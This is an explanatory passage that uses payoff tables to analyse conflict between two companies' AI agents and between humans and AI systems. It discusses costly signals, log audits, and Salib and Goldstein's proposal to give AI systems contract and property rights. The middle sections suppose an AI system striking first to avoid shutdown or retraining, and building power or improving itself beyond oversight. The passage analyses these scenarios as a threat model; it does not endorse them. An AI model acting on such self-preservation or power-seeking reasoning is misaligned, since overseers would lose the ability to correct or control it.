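Birch's agent could ask whether Alder is running a backup. Suppose Alder replies with a digitally signed backup schedule that no attacker can forge, and this lets the agent dismiss 90% of its 999 false alarms. The agent would then make about 100 mistaken strikes and still detect the same 95 attacks. Two independent checks of Birch's own data did better in the earlier calculation, but asking provides information that only Alder has.

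Asking first delays the response to real attacks. If a mistaken strike does 10 points of harm to Birch and 90 to Alder, asking first prevents about 89,900 points of harm. Spread over the 95 real attacks, this means asking reduces total harm unless the delay adds more than about 950 points of damage to each one. But if Birch counts only its own losses, it will stop asking once the delay adds more than about 95 points per attack. The rule therefore has to require Birch to ask, because Birch may not choose to even when asking would reduce total harm.

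Alder can say that it is running a backup even if it is attacking. In the original table of payoffs, if Birch waits, it gets 3 points when Alder also waits and 0 when Alder attacks. If Birch attacks, it gets 2 points when Alder waits and 1 when Alder attacks. Birch therefore wants Alder to wait whatever Birch plans to do, so it would promise peace in either case. The same is true of Alder, so neither side learns much from the other's promise.

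In a 2013 model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay, even minor misperceptions can stop states from cooperating, and talking beforehand often doesn't help. Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can restore trust, so whether it helps depends on the kind of uncertainty the two sides face. The experiments with language models don't settle whether talking helps, because attacks declined before the agents could read each other's messages.

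Another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, argues that states can build trust through costly signals, steps that a peaceful state would take but an aggressive one would consider too great a sacrifice. In 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without demanding anything in return.

If Alder waits when it trusts Birch and attacks when it doesn't, the table of payoffs shows that a peaceful Birch gains 2 points from being trusted, because it gets 3 for mutual peace instead of 1 for a fight. A Birch that plans to attack either way gains only 1 point, because it gets 2 for a surprise attack instead of 1. A signal that takes 1.5 points from Birch is therefore worth sending only if Birch is peaceful. But if a surprise attack brought 3 points or more, an aggressive Birch would gain at least as much from being trusted as a peaceful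 one, so no deduction would deter only the aggressive Birch from sending the signal.

A signal works better if sending it barely affects a peaceful agent but hinders an attacker. For example, Birch could ask Alder to pause its transfer for 10 seconds. Pausing a real backup would make almost no difference to Alder, whereas pausing an attack would give Birch time to find the intruder. Alder could also let an auditor read its agent's logs, which would matter little to a peaceful company but could ruin a planned surprise attack. Acharya and Ramsay's warning applies to promises that require no sacrifice, so it doesn't rule out measures like these.

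### Rights to trade instead of rights to fight

The rules so far try to make attacking less attractive, but making peace more valuable may also help. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving future human-level AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. None of these rights permits the use of force.

In one model, humans and AI systems are the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. For humans, "attacking" includes switching an AI system off or retraining it to have different goals. The law lets companies do this because they own their systems, and an AI system that wanted to keep its goals would have a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, since it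 already expects to be shut down.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would be fragile because humans would lose whatever the AI systems gained. Suppose a side that attacks alone gets 3,999 points instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of those points to make obeying as good for the AI systems as fighting back. That would leave humans with at most 2,999, less than they would get by not attacking.

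Courts could enforce small trades that benefit both sides, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine formula. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. If each trade brings each side 3 points, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 points from attacking, so neither side would have a motive to attack for gain.

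Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, although these cities may differ in other ways. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade a mix of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In the rocket experiment, too, fewer pairs fought when they could trade.

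Trade doesn't remove the pre-emptive motive, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their new game is a stag hunt. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's test requires peace to be worth more than 5,000 + 1,000 − 0 = 6,000 points, so it would take more than 2,000 deals instead of 1,667.

The calculation also assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just require more deals, but sometimes no number of deals would be enough. If each deal is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 300 points. For the total to exceed 5,000, the drop from each deal to the next would have to be below 0.06%. That is plausible if the two sides make thousands of deals a day, but not if they make one a month.

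Another objection is that AI systems may eventually have no reason to trade with people. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a system better than humans at everything might hire people for some tasks to save its computer chips for more valuable work. They accept that this argument would fail if the system was short of something people also need to survive, such as energy.

AI systems could also use their earnings to become powerful enough to win a war easily. Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. They argue that the rights would make such rules enforceable, because an AI system with property has something to lose. Such enforcement works only if people notice violations in time, which would be difficult if the systems improved quickly.

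The proposal concerns conflict between humans and AI systems, so it would need changes to work between rival agents. Alder and Birch can already make contracts and sue each other, so giving their agents the same rights adds little if the agents only pursue the companies' goals. The companies could instead sign a contract that requires each agent to ask before striking and sets damages for mistaken strikes. The damages could serve as the penalty that made peace possible in the earlier examples, as long as the companies passed that penalty on to their agents through instructions or training.

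If the agents had goals of their own, each would need property that a court could seize and something to sell that its rival wanted. The court would also need to know which agent had broken a contract, which is difficult when an agent can copy itself. Salib discusses the problem of telling AI systems apart in an interview on episode 44 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025). A court could make every copy liable for what any of them did, but an agent could then escape liability by moving its property to a new system that claimed to be unrelated.

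The court would also have to still be working after the conflict. Two companies' agents are unlikely to destroy the legal system, so their contracts are more credible than a contract between humans and a very powerful AI. But a lawsuit can take years, and an agent that expects its rival to disable it within seconds may still strike first. The agent would also need a quicker remedy, such as a hosting company that could restore its systems the same night.
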